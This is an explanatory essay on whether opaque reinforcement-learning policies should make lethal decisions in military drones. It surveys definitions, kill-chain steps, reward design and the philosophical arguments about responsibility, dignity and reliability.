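# Should Opaque Reinforcement-Learning Policies Control Lethal Force in Military Drones?

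## What it means to give a learned policy the decision to kill

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon, like a loitering munition, which circles over an area and then dives into its target. For most of these aircraft's history, a person far away has watched the video, chosen the target and given the command to fire. An autonomous weapon system does not need that person. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets US policy on such systems, defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat this definition as the standard one in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Government experts meeting at the United Nations agreed in 2026 on much the same wording for lethal systems, but added loss of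 life as a condition.

That definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, and so do missiles that home on radar transmitters. But engineers can now train the part of the weapon that chooses the target and when to attack, instead of writing out the conditions for an attack. In reinforcement learning (RL), they let this controller act, score the results, and adjust it until it scores higher. The trained rule, or policy, turns what the system senses into what it does. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Controllers of this kind have already flown fighter aircraft in trials. Whether one should also make the decision to kill is a separate question from whether it can fly, though the two are easy to confuse when the same drone does both.

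### The steps of an attack

Military staffs call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. For targets that turn up during an operation, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps: find, fix (identify), track, target (decide), engage (release the weapon) and assess.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. To identify it, staff turn more sensors on it, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit. Tracking means keeping it in view. If the sensors lose it, staff may have to identify or even find it again. In the "decide" step, they choose the effect they want and the weapon to use, check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and an estimate of collateral damage, and obtain approval. Deciding can be the longest step. At release, someone confirms that the target is hostile and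 sends the order to the weapon's operator. During assessment, staff determine what the attack did and whether to repeat it.

The legal checks apply three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the first group. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible measure to spare civilians, including giving warnings.

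Engineers could automate part of every step, but different steps would need different tools. The table compares hand-written rules, a recognition network trained on images labelled by people, and an RL policy.

| Step | Hand-written rules | Recognition network | RL policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Flag any signal on a stored list | Flag shapes that resemble vehicles | Choose where to search |
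| Identify | Match a signal to a known type | Sort images into types | Move to get a better view |
| Track | Predict position by formula | Recognise the object again after a gap | Fly so as to keep it in view |
| Decide | Forbid attacks in listed places | Supply evidence, but no choice | Choose between attacking and waiting |
| Release | Fire when fixed conditions hold | Fire only if a rule links label to weapon | Issue the attack command itself |
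| Assess | Compare results with a checklist | Compare images before and after | Choose whether to look again or attack again |

Recognition is most useful early in the chain. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether an object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, its intent, which staff may infer from its course relative to friendly forces. Labelled images are well suited to identifying platform type but poorly suited to judging intent, which depends on what the people concerned are doing over time and why.

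The steps also run together in practice. When the aircraft that detects a target is itself armed, finding and identifying can happen almost at once, and staff may complete the decision and the release without a lengthy approval. A drone that runs the whole chain on board shortens it further, and software must then perform any legal check that people did not finish before launch. Which steps a military automates therefore matters a great deal. Lundgren and Wood consider software that follows a target already identified by a human much less troubling than software that finds the target.

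### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

An RL problem has four parts. The state is what the controller senses, the action is what it does next, the reward is the number it receives afterwards, and the policy is the rule that turns states into actions. For example, a controller that heats an office might have a state made up of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day. Every 15 minutes, it chooses whether to turn the boiler on or off. Its reward is −1 for each 15 minutes of burning fuel and a further −4 for each 15 minutes in which people sit in a cold room.

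Training aims at a large total over time and not at the best reward in the next moment. It searches for a policy that makes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that the office takes an hour to warm up, that staff arrive at eight, and that γ is close to 1. A controller that waits until eight burns fuel for four quarter-hours while people shiver, and scores about 4 × (−1) + 4 × (−4) = −20 for the warming-up. One that starts at seven scores about −4. After enough trials the controller will probably start at seven, though nobody ever wrote a rule about seven o'clock. If the policy is a neural network, that habit lies spread across its weights, and an engineer who opens the file finds numbers and no sentence about mornings.

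A recognition network learns from images that people have labeled, and it outputs a label with a confidence score, such as "truck, 0.93". A person or another program must then decide how to act on that label. An RL policy learns from scores instead of correct answers, and it outputs the action itself. To train one for a weapon, someone must assign numbers in advance to outcomes such as missing an enemy or killing a civilian, or leave some of them out of the score. Training then settles the trade-off between these outcomes long before the drone encounters either situation.

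Engineers can freeze a policy's weights before deployment so that it does not keep learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept learning in use almost certainly could not pass the testing that militaries must do before they field it. That is a serious objection to learning in the field, but it does not apply to a frozen policy.

### When a policy holds the decision

A policy holds the decision to kill when its output is enough to cause an attack without any later human action. This definition concerns what causes the attack and does not imply that the policy has a mind. It is therefore compatible with Lundgren and Wood's view that machines only "execute processes" and never decide anything in the moral or legal sense.

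Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe security services using an opaque recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human has to decide how to respond, they review the footage, see no weapon, and do nothing. If the same system is built into a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, the same mistake can kill, even though the network's error rate is unchanged. The system in this case makes the decision to attack without RL, as would any network combined with a rule such as "attack if the score exceeds 0.9". Much of the public argument about autonomous weapons therefore applies well beyond RL, and evidence about misread images does not by itself show how a learned choice to attack would turn out.

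The word "later" is important in this definition because somebody always launches the drone. The US directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Under the causal test, the swarm's software now makes the decision to attack each tank it picks, because the human chose a formation that no longer exists. The directive's 2023 categories may not last, since President Trump ordered an update by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The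 U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Who makes the decision to kill can also depend as much on orders as on engineering, so the same software could make it on one mission and not on the next. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out its whole mission unaided. Anduril markets it with an operator who supervises and can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target.

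Writers usually classify these arrangements by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an attack but need not approve it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops attacks, and Ukrainian intelligence has reported that Russia's V2U munition works this way. In the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), a pistol's user is in the loop because the pistol fires only when somebody pulls the trigger. A driver on cruise control is on the loop because the driver can take over again. The entry places a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone out of the loop, even though its commander could switch it off.

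These labels do not match the official ones. *Warfare* treats on-the-loop weapons as semi-autonomous, Just Security uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human in the loop, and the US directive counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can override it. The directive's definition is more useful here because an operator who can only veto an attack does not have to approve it, so the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails. A policy with a human on the loop therefore still makes the decision. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee control either. Wood and Rebera point out that the person may understand the system too little or may be unable to react in time.

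### Older automatic weapons and AI-powered ones

Israel's Harpy, in service since around 1990, loiters until it senses an enemy radar and then destroys it, with no human action after launch. The think tank CNAS (2021) recounts that the United States also eventually fielded weapons that handled every function of an engagement autonomously. The US definition of autonomous weapons is based on the operator's role rather than the weapon's technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it puts these weapons in the same class as a drone run by a neural network.

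*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes to separate the two by behaviour. Under its scheme, a military system needs extra oversight if it meets two criteria. First, it must depend on machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks particular to AI: it may misidentify targets, escalate unpredictably, drift in performance after deployment, or degrade in conditions unlike its training data. Second, at least one learned capability must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force with some autonomy, whether or not a human oversees it. The Harpy falls outside the scheme because its simple tracking function makes it predictable. The scheme is also broader than one influential earlier definition, which covered only weapons that expand their own capabilities beyond human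 expectations and so would exempt most of what militaries now field or will field soon.

The criteria are too broad for a question about RL, because they include software that only advises a commander and treat recognition networks the same as RL policies. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems as examples, from Russia's Lancet munition to American planning software, and give each one's developer, use and status, but not how it was trained. The list is good evidence that militaries are putting AI into weapons and command systems, but it does not show that any of them has let an RL policy decide to attack.

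### Three meanings of "black box"

People on both sides call learned controllers black boxes, and they mean at least three things by it.

People who call a policy opaque sometimes mean that nobody can tell why it makes the decisions it does. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of this opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a person with enough skill and time could understand it, but it has too many weights to go through or is retrained before the person can finish. It is opaque in principle when nobody is in a position to understand it, for instance because nobody can tell which parts of the program came from its designers and which from patterns in the data. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

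Some critics object that nobody can guarantee how a learned policy will behave. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Performance can drop quickly outside the training conditions, even after changes that a person would think irrelevant. This defect is different from unreadability. Engineers can test a network they cannot read thousands of times and learn how often it errs in those conditions, while a programmer who can read every line of a hand-written program may still be surprised by what it does in a new place. The two defects can make each other worse, however. Wood and Rebera argue that users who do not know what causes a system's mistakes may be unable to confine it to situations where it will not make them.

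The remaining meaning of "opaque" is secret, for commercial or military reasons. The makers may know much about how the weapon performs while everyone else has to trust what they say. The public account of who makes the final decision on an Altius strike comes from the head of the company that sells the weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that states could agree on common testing standards without disclosing sensitive details, and have their own staff run the tests. That might improve the testing, but outsiders would still have to trust the results.

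Opponents of giving a learned policy the decision to kill argue that a commander who cannot find out why a drone attacked is badly placed to answer for it. Their legal arguments rely more on the lack of guarantees about how the policy will behave. People more open to these weapons tend to point to performance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want regulation and not a blanket ban, put real-world performance ahead of interpretability, which they regard as poorly standardised for complex models. Wood and Rebera instead accept that users may never understand the system and rely on the trained judgement of the people who deploy it. A good test record resolves the concern about guarantees, at least for the conditions tested, but it does not explain why the drone killed any particular person. Secrecy is a particular problem for the defenders, because the strength of a case built on test results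 depends on whether independent reviewers can examine the tests.

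## The moral arguments for and against

Philosophers were arguing about autonomous weapons long before anyone trained a neural network to fly a fighter aircraft, and most of their arguments concern any machine that picks its own targets, whatever software it runs. Several of the best-known objections don't depend on whether anyone can understand the machine's workings, so they apply to transparent policies as much as to opaque ones.

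### Fewer civilian deaths

The roboticist Ronald Arkin set out the best-known case for delegation in a 2009 book. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and fear and anger are among the reasons.
2. Machines feel neither.
3. Machines could therefore come to obey those laws more consistently than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians.
4. If fewer people would die, militaries may use the machines.

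Schieman explains that Arkin asked only that machines improve on the conduct of human soldiers, not that they be perfect. To help achieve this, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. His evidence about soldiers came mainly from a US Army medical survey during the Iraq War. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls "staggering" both the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had seen and not reported, and their professed ignorance of what a war crime is.

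The survey supports the first premise and leaves the third open. A machine that never gets angry can still mistake a shovel for a rifle, and it also feels no pity. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, whose sniper team in Afghanistan watched a little girl with a herd of goats circle their position and radio it to the Taliban. She may have been a lawful target, and a weapon built only to obey the law might have shot her, but nobody on the team did.

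A more careful version of the argument leaves emotions out and compares results. The Belfer Center's *Ethical Imperatives for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in 2020, holds that a weapon is more ethical than a human operator for a given task if it is demonstrably more accurate and precise. On this view, the weapon should be judged against the human error rate under similar conditions, because demanding near-perfection could keep a flawed machine out of service while people who make more errors keep doing the job.

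A lower total can still be unfair to somebody. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, work through this problem with a population of 20 million people who each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 of them will die. A government could lower the total in several ways:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
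| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove it for half, halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the others | 10 |
| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it leaves a million people facing five times their original risk. Critics suspect that autonomous weapons shift risk in the same way, protecting one country's soldiers while exposing another country's civilians to malfunctions. Simpson and Müller reply that the comparison fails if those civilians would face less danger from the machines than from an all-human army. The case would then resemble removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest, so everyone would gain, though some would gain more. Quartering everyone's risk would be fairer,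 but the technology does not make that possible.

Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The danger to civilians must be lower than an all-human force would pose, and as low as the technology allows. The second condition seems to forbid removing the operator if a drone whose operator approves each attack kills fewer civilians than the same drone on its own, even if the autonomous drone already does better than infantry. Simpson and Müller leave open whether the danger to civilians will fall. They report that Arkin expects it to, while the roboticist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. The humanitarian case is a good argument for using any weapon that meets both conditions, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular RL policy will meet them.

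### Protecting soldiers, speed and jamming

Commanders also have duties to their own troops. If a machine can do a dangerous job as well as a soldier, sending the soldier risks a life needlessly. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, cites the strategist Thomas Adams, who argues that people are the most valuable and vulnerable part of any weapon system and that militaries should remove them from it as far as possible.

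Pilots' physical safety is a strong argument for uncrewed aircraft, but it gives little reason to let the aircraft decide to kill, since a remote pilot is already far from the fighting. Autonomous weapons might still spare operators moral injury, a lasting distress over what they have done. The Belfer Center article notes that snipers and drone operators can suffer it, as they may watch a person for a long time before killing them. But the familiarity that causes the injury may also lead some operators to hold their fire.

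A better argument concerns civilians. A crew under threat may accept some harm to bystanders to protect itself, whereas a machine can wait. *Virtues and Rules in War* makes the related point that conduct permissible for a soldier in the thick of battle may be impermissible for a pilot thousands of miles away. Such harm would be even harder to excuse from a drone with nobody on board. Whether an RL policy would show this restraint depends on its training, because a reward function that heavily penalised losing the aircraft could teach the policy to protect it at bystanders' expense.

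Leaders may also start more wars if they risk none of their own soldiers. Bellaby attributes this objection to the philosopher Peter Asaro, and Simpson and Müller take it seriously. The objection also applies to remotely piloted drones.

Sparrow (2007) opposes delegating lethal decisions to machines, but *Killer Robots* gives one of the clearest accounts of the military pressure to do so. Sparrow expects combat, especially in the air, to become too fast for a person to make decisions in time. A supervised weapon also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or attack. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will have a powerful incentive to follow.

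A forecast that armies will give in to pressure to use autonomous weapons does not make using them right. Simpson and Müller point out that many states gave up anti-personnel landmines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty despite similar pressure. Speed and jamming also do not affect every attack. A missile seconds from impact leaves no time for approval, but a lorry parked in a village usually does, and a drone that loses its link can hold its fire or return to base. How much the military loses by this depends on what the attack would have achieved. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons are most likely to meet their conditions in air-to-air combat, underwater, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. The need for speed is often high there, and a mistake would endanger few civilians.

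### The responsibility gap

Suppose that an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It identified them correctly and knew they were surrendering, but its software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow uses this case to ask who should stand trial, and argues:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
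2. The designers cannot, unless they were negligent, because they could neither control nor predict the machine's choice.
3. The commander cannot, because the orders did not determine that choice.
4. The machine cannot, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot undergo punishment.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such machines to war.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but understand too little to be blamed for what they do.

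The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to 2004, when *The responsibility gap* (Matthias) argued that people are responsible only for what they control and sufficiently understand. An ordinary machine's manual passes control from the maker to the user by listing what the machine will do, but a machine that learns in use comes to behave in ways its manual doesn't cover. In one of the paper's examples, a lift system in an office tower uses RL to adapt to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and the people who run the building did nothing wrong.

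Matthias held that errors are unavoidable in reinforcement learning because the system learns by trial and error in the place where it works. This argument does not apply to a frozen policy, which still makes errors but does not learn by trial and error on the people below. Matthias also observed that people can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing how it behaves, which is true of a frozen policy as well.

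Simpson and Müller dispute the comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. They write that when the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted children and armed them, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were clearly responsible for the killings. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is negligent, they argue, even if that person is nearly competent. Commanders who send out a nearly autonomous weapon would be responsible for what it does, just as an adult who hands a learner driver the keys and walks away is responsible for the crash.

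Simpson and Müller base their own account on an analogy with bridges. Engineers must build a bridge to a required level of reliability, officials must check it, and drivers must respect its weight limit. If it collapses because someone failed in one of these duties, that person is to blame. But nobody is to blame if it collapses under rain that comes once in 300 years, and building for such rain would have wasted resources. A military could apply the same reasoning to a weapon. If the morally required standard allowed, say, one civilian death for every hundred combatants attacked, and everybody did their part, nobody would be to blame for that death. Simpson and Müller still distinguish blame from responsibility. For example, a drug company that sells a useful medicine with known side effects may owe compensation to a patient it harms, even though selling the drug was justified.

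Sparrow agrees that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but he thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon is "really" choosing its targets. His argument therefore depends heavily on what "really" choosing means. Simpson and Müller suggest that Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only when a system can choose its own ends. An RL policy does not do this in the relevant sense, because people chose what its training would reward, even if it finds ways of earning the reward that they did not expect.

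The commander who launches the drone therefore remains responsible, although Bellaby objects that people would then have to answer for particular decisions that they can neither control nor reasonably predict. Signing a document that accepts responsibility for everything a drone does would not make it fair to blame a general for all of it. It seems fairer to judge commanders on the decision to launch, given what they knew or should have found out, than to treat each of the drone's choices as their own. On that view, nobody would be to blame for some wrongful deaths. This gap in responsibility is narrower than the one Sparrow describes and resembles those that other dangerous technologies leave, but it still counts against using such drones. Whether a court could convict the commander is a separate, legal question.

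### Dignity

Some people would object to the drone even if it never hit the wrong person. Christof Heyns argued in a report to the United Nations, quoted in Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". The reasoning is roughly that killing a person respectfully, so far as that is possible, requires understanding what a death is. Machines don't understand this, so a person whom a machine selects for death suffers an extra wrong, even if they were a lawful target. Sparrow similarly argues that the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that without this we treat them "like vermin".

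The usual reply is that artillery shells do not deliberate either. Few people now think that being killed by artillery is more insulting than being killed with a bayonet, and Simpson and Müller expect autonomous weapons to become just as familiar. They borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury only by convention. MacIntosh (2017) likewise sees little ethical difference between deploying a robot and deploying a soldier, because in both cases a commander gives a task to an agent that is then outside the commander's direct control. In a companion paper, MacIntosh answers objections to these weapons from Heyns, Asaro and others, including objections about dignity.

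The artillery reply is weaker than it looks because, although a shell does not deliberate, somebody normally chose what to aim it at. A landmine is a closer parallel because nobody decides who will step on it, and Sparrow condemns mines partly for that reason. The dignity objection might then apply to many weapons that armies already have, or had until recently. That would not refute the objection, but it would mean that it is not specific to AI.

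Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a version of the dignity objection that applies to autonomous weapons but not to long-range weapons guided by humans. They propose that soldiers have in effect made a contract with one another. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human fighters, who can understand what a life is worth, and a commander who sends a machine breaks that contract. This explains why a soldier might have a complaint even when the attack is lawful. However, it is unclear whether soldiers have agreed to anything so specific, and the contract offers nothing to civilians, who never gave up the right to anyone. These difficulties will probably not persuade people who find the dignity objection compelling to abandon it, but it is hard to say how many additional deaths would be acceptable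 for the sake of respecting it.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better technology could never remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first half of their argument in three steps. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write that judgement down as a complete set of principles. Nobody can do this, because any rules, however subtle, will sometimes be plainly wrong to follow mechanically. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

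Machine learning seems to defeat the first step, since a trained system works out its own patterns from examples. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* therefore treats the argument as based on an outdated picture of AI. This reply only partly works for RL, because developers who don't have to write a rule for every situation still have to write the reward function. If a list of principles can't capture moral judgement, it is not obvious that a score could.

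The other half of the argument applies even if the machine behaves perfectly. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule. They suggest that most of us would still not want an army to recruit such people as a policy, because sociopaths are unmoved by the reasons that make killing right or wrong. Under just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how to fight, combatants must act with the right intention. A machine cannot meet this requirement because it has no such intentions.

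Philosophical Disquisitions counters this argument with a hypothetical comparison between a slow soldier of sound moral judgement, who picks an inappropriate target 20% of the time, and a machine that understands nothing but makes that mistake 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, the soldier would make fifteen more mistakes despite having better motives. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons, and that a weapon that cannot act for bad ones may be preferable. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound.

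The argument from Purves and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with Sparrow's, because his responsibility gap requires a machine that makes its own choices, while they deny that machines act for reasons at all. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both arguments as resting on an incoherent assumption. Purves and colleagues do not claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are always wrong. They regard the lack of reasons as a moral objection that always applies but that a large enough improvement on human soldiers could outweigh. This modest claim is plausible, but it makes the decision depend on the same comparison of error rates as Arkin's argument.

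### Whether a known error rate is enough

Suppose testers have found that a drone attacks wrongly in 1 of every 100 encounters and that soldiers do worse, but nobody can explain why the drone fires when it does. Does the lack of an explanation change who is responsible for its attacks?

On the usual view, a policy's opacity does not remove the commander's responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers describes two common conditions for moral responsibility. The person's action must cause the outcome, and the person must have been aware in some form of its possible moral consequences. A commander who launches the drone after reading its test report meets both. People are often responsible for risks they do not understand. A driver who knows that the brakes sometimes fail is responsible for the crash even if he knows nothing about hydraulics. If anything, he is more to blame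 for setting off without finding out why they fail.

But a single error rate is an average over the test encounters, and it can be much lower than the rate where a commander plans to use the drone. Imagine that the tests consisted of 1,000 encounters, 950 with military vehicles and 50 with tractors. The drone made no mistakes about the military vehicles but attacked ten of the tractors, so its overall error rate was 1%. A commander who sends it to a farming district at harvest time, where half of the vehicles are tractors, should expect an error rate of about 10%. Testers could report tractors separately, but only if they suspect that tractors are the problem. With an opaque policy, the cause might be something that nobody thought to record, such as the angle of the sun or the presence of a trailer.

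Devitt compares control over a weapon to archery. An expert archer senses the changing wind and shoots in a lull, while a novice lets go and hopes to hit the target. A commander who knows only an opaque policy's average error rate is responsible for the decision to use force, but does not know which conditions make the policy more likely to err.

A good test record can also be partly luck. In another of Devitt's examples, a soldier correctly takes someone for a civilian because the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The belief is true but badly founded, since the charity treats fighters too. A policy might pass its tests by relying on a similar clue, and its score would be no different from that of a policy relying on a sound one. An enemy who discovers the clue can exploit it. This is a serious weakness of arguments from reliability in war, because the enemy is trying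 to make the weapon unreliable.

Sparrow holds that the relatives of someone killed by a drone are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Knowing that the drone errs once in a hundred encounters does not answer either question. The Belfer Center article argues that autonomous systems could improve accountability, because they record what their sensors detected and what they did, and this record is more accurate than a frightened soldier's memory. Investigators can use such a record to reconstruct the event, but it does not explain why the policy treated those sensor readings as grounds for an attack.

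Being able to read the policy might not satisfy the family either. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes causes from reasons. A model's explanation of its output can at best give the chain of events that led to it, whereas justifying an act means giving reasons for it, which only a person can do. If so, whoever sent the drone there should tell the family what they hoped to achieve and why they thought the danger to bystanders acceptable. A commander can still do this when the policy is opaque, but the answer will be incomplete because the commander cannot say why the drone struck that person rather than another.

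Opacity also makes it harder to tell negligence from misfortune. Simpson and Müller observe that one patient's hallucinations do not show whether an anti-malarial drug is performing as it should; only the rate among many patients does. Likewise, one wrongful attack does not show whether a drone is exceeding a permitted error rate of 1%. Investigators who could read the drone's policy might find and correct a defect after the first wrongful attack, but if the policy is opaque, they may have to wait for more wrongful deaths.

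### Soldiers as black boxes

A common reply to concerns about opacity is that human soldiers are opaque too. Armies do not inspect soldiers' brains before arming them, people's explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable, and their judgement gets worse when they are hungry, exhausted or afraid. By this argument, a rule that barred opaque decision-makers from using lethal force would also bar soldiers.

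Opacity alone does not disqualify a policy from controlling lethal force. In one respect, a policy is easier to assess than a human recruit, because testers can put it through the same encounter thousands of times.

In other respects the comparison favours the soldier. A commander can explain an order, ask the soldier to repeat it, and describe a case that never came up in training. Before leaving the base, the soldier can ask what to do if the enemy is carrying a white flag. People also share a lot of ordinary knowledge, so a commander has a fair idea of when soldiers go wrong, such as when they are tired or have just lost a friend. Nobody has that kind of familiarity with how neural networks go wrong. Scharre's team did not need to have trained for a girl with a herd of goats and a radio, but testers would include her in a drone's trials only if they had already thought of her.

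Errors also spread differently, because soldiers vary, and one who misreads a situation may have a colleague who does not. A military could load the same policy into a thousand drones, and the same trailer might then fool all of them at once. Finally, a soldier can refuse an order and be punished afterwards, so at least one person who took part in the killing can answer for it. Sparrow's argument about punishment is more persuasive as an account of this difference between soldiers and drones than as a proof that nobody is responsible.

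High enough reliability could compensate for some of these differences. But the comparison with soldiers does not show that policies are that reliable, and it does not justify testing them only as thoroughly as armies test recruits.

### The argument from medicine

Doctors have thought harder than soldiers about acting without explanations. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. But some well-explained treatments have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and much of the tissue around it, because of a plausible theory about how cancer returns. It took clinical trials to show that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there is usually some theory of why each should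 work.

Some writers on medical AI conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simple, understandable models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". In war, the argument would be that rejecting a more accurate drone because nobody can understand how it makes decisions sacrifices lives for intellectual comfort.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, arguing that clinicians may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. A well-known case shows one reason. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home could have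 killed patients with asthma. The network's developers chose a less accurate model that they could read and whose weight for asthma they could correct.

Even if the argument from medicine is right about medicine, it relies on conditions that war often lacks. Drug trials compare similar groups of patients, and doctors usually learn what happened to them. A drone's operators may never find out whether the people it killed were fighters. Enemy forces can also study a drone and use camouflage and decoys to deceive it, a problem that drug trials don't face. Independent regulators examine drug trials, while a military may keep its tests secret. Civilians also have no way to refuse the risk from a drone, whereas patients can normally refuse a treatment.

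Reliability may still matter at least as much as explanation, but it is harder to prove in war, and that proof was the reason it was acceptable to do without an explanation. Something close to the medical standard of proof may be possible for a narrow task with plentiful data, such as shooting down incoming missiles over open sea. It is hard to see what trial could meet that standard for finding fighters in a town.

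### If the policy were readable

Several moral objections would remain even if engineers could replace the opaque policy with rules that made exactly the same decisions and that a commander could understand. A machine would still select people for death, so the objection from dignity would stand. The machine would still not be acting for the right reasons, because following readable rules does not give it any concern for human life. Leaders might still start wars too easily. Some deaths would still be nobody's fault, since commanders who had read every rule could still face an event so rare that they could not be blamed for failing to prepare for it.

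Readable rules would make other complaints much weaker. Commanders would have a better chance of seeing that the policy attacks things with trailers, and could keep it away from farms or demand a change. They would find it harder to claim that a mistake was unforeseeable, so Matthias's responsibility gap would narrow and more of the blame would fall on identifiable people. A family could learn which rule led to the attack and who approved it. But a rule such as "attack if the vehicle is military" only moves the opacity to the component that recognises military vehicles, which is usually a network with millions of weights.

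A readable policy might not make the same decisions as an opaque one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the assumption that readable models are generally less accurate, but suppose that in tests a readable drone made three wrongful attacks per hundred and an opaque one made two. If both rates held in battle, choosing the readable drone would mean accepting one more wrongful attack in every hundred so that people could better understand and correct the rest, which would be hard to defend to the person killed in that attack. But the rates come from tests, and the commander can better check whether the readable drone's rate will hold in battle. A small advantage in testing is therefore a poor reason to prefer the opaque drone, though a large one that held up under hostile and varied conditions would be a good reason.

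## Why a trained policy can do what nobody intended

A policy that scored well in training may still not do what its engineers wanted. The score may have measured the wrong thing, or the policy may have learned something that works only under training conditions. These failures can look the same from outside. If a drone attacks a farmer's lorry, the penalty for mistakes may have been too low, or the reward function may have been good but the training scenes had no lorries in them. A better reward function would fix only the first problem.

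### The price of a mistake

Take a very simple version of the decision to attack. The policy faces one target and can attack or hold. Attacking scores 1 if the target is lawful and −c if it is a civilian, and holding scores 0. If the target is lawful with probability p, the expected score for attacking is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p).

Attacking pays when this is greater than zero, which is the same as

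p > c/(1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 when c = 1, 0.9 when c = 9, and 0.99 when c = 99. A real network does not have to calculate p, but if training succeeds, it will behave roughly as if it did.

A policy can learn to attack at 90% confidence without anyone writing that rule. Whoever chose c = 9 set that threshold, and also treated one civilian's life as equal in value to nine lawful targets. The legal rule of proportionality instead calls for a judgement about each attack. Leaving civilians out of the formula does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to setting c = 0, and the policy will then attack if there is any chance that the target is lawful.

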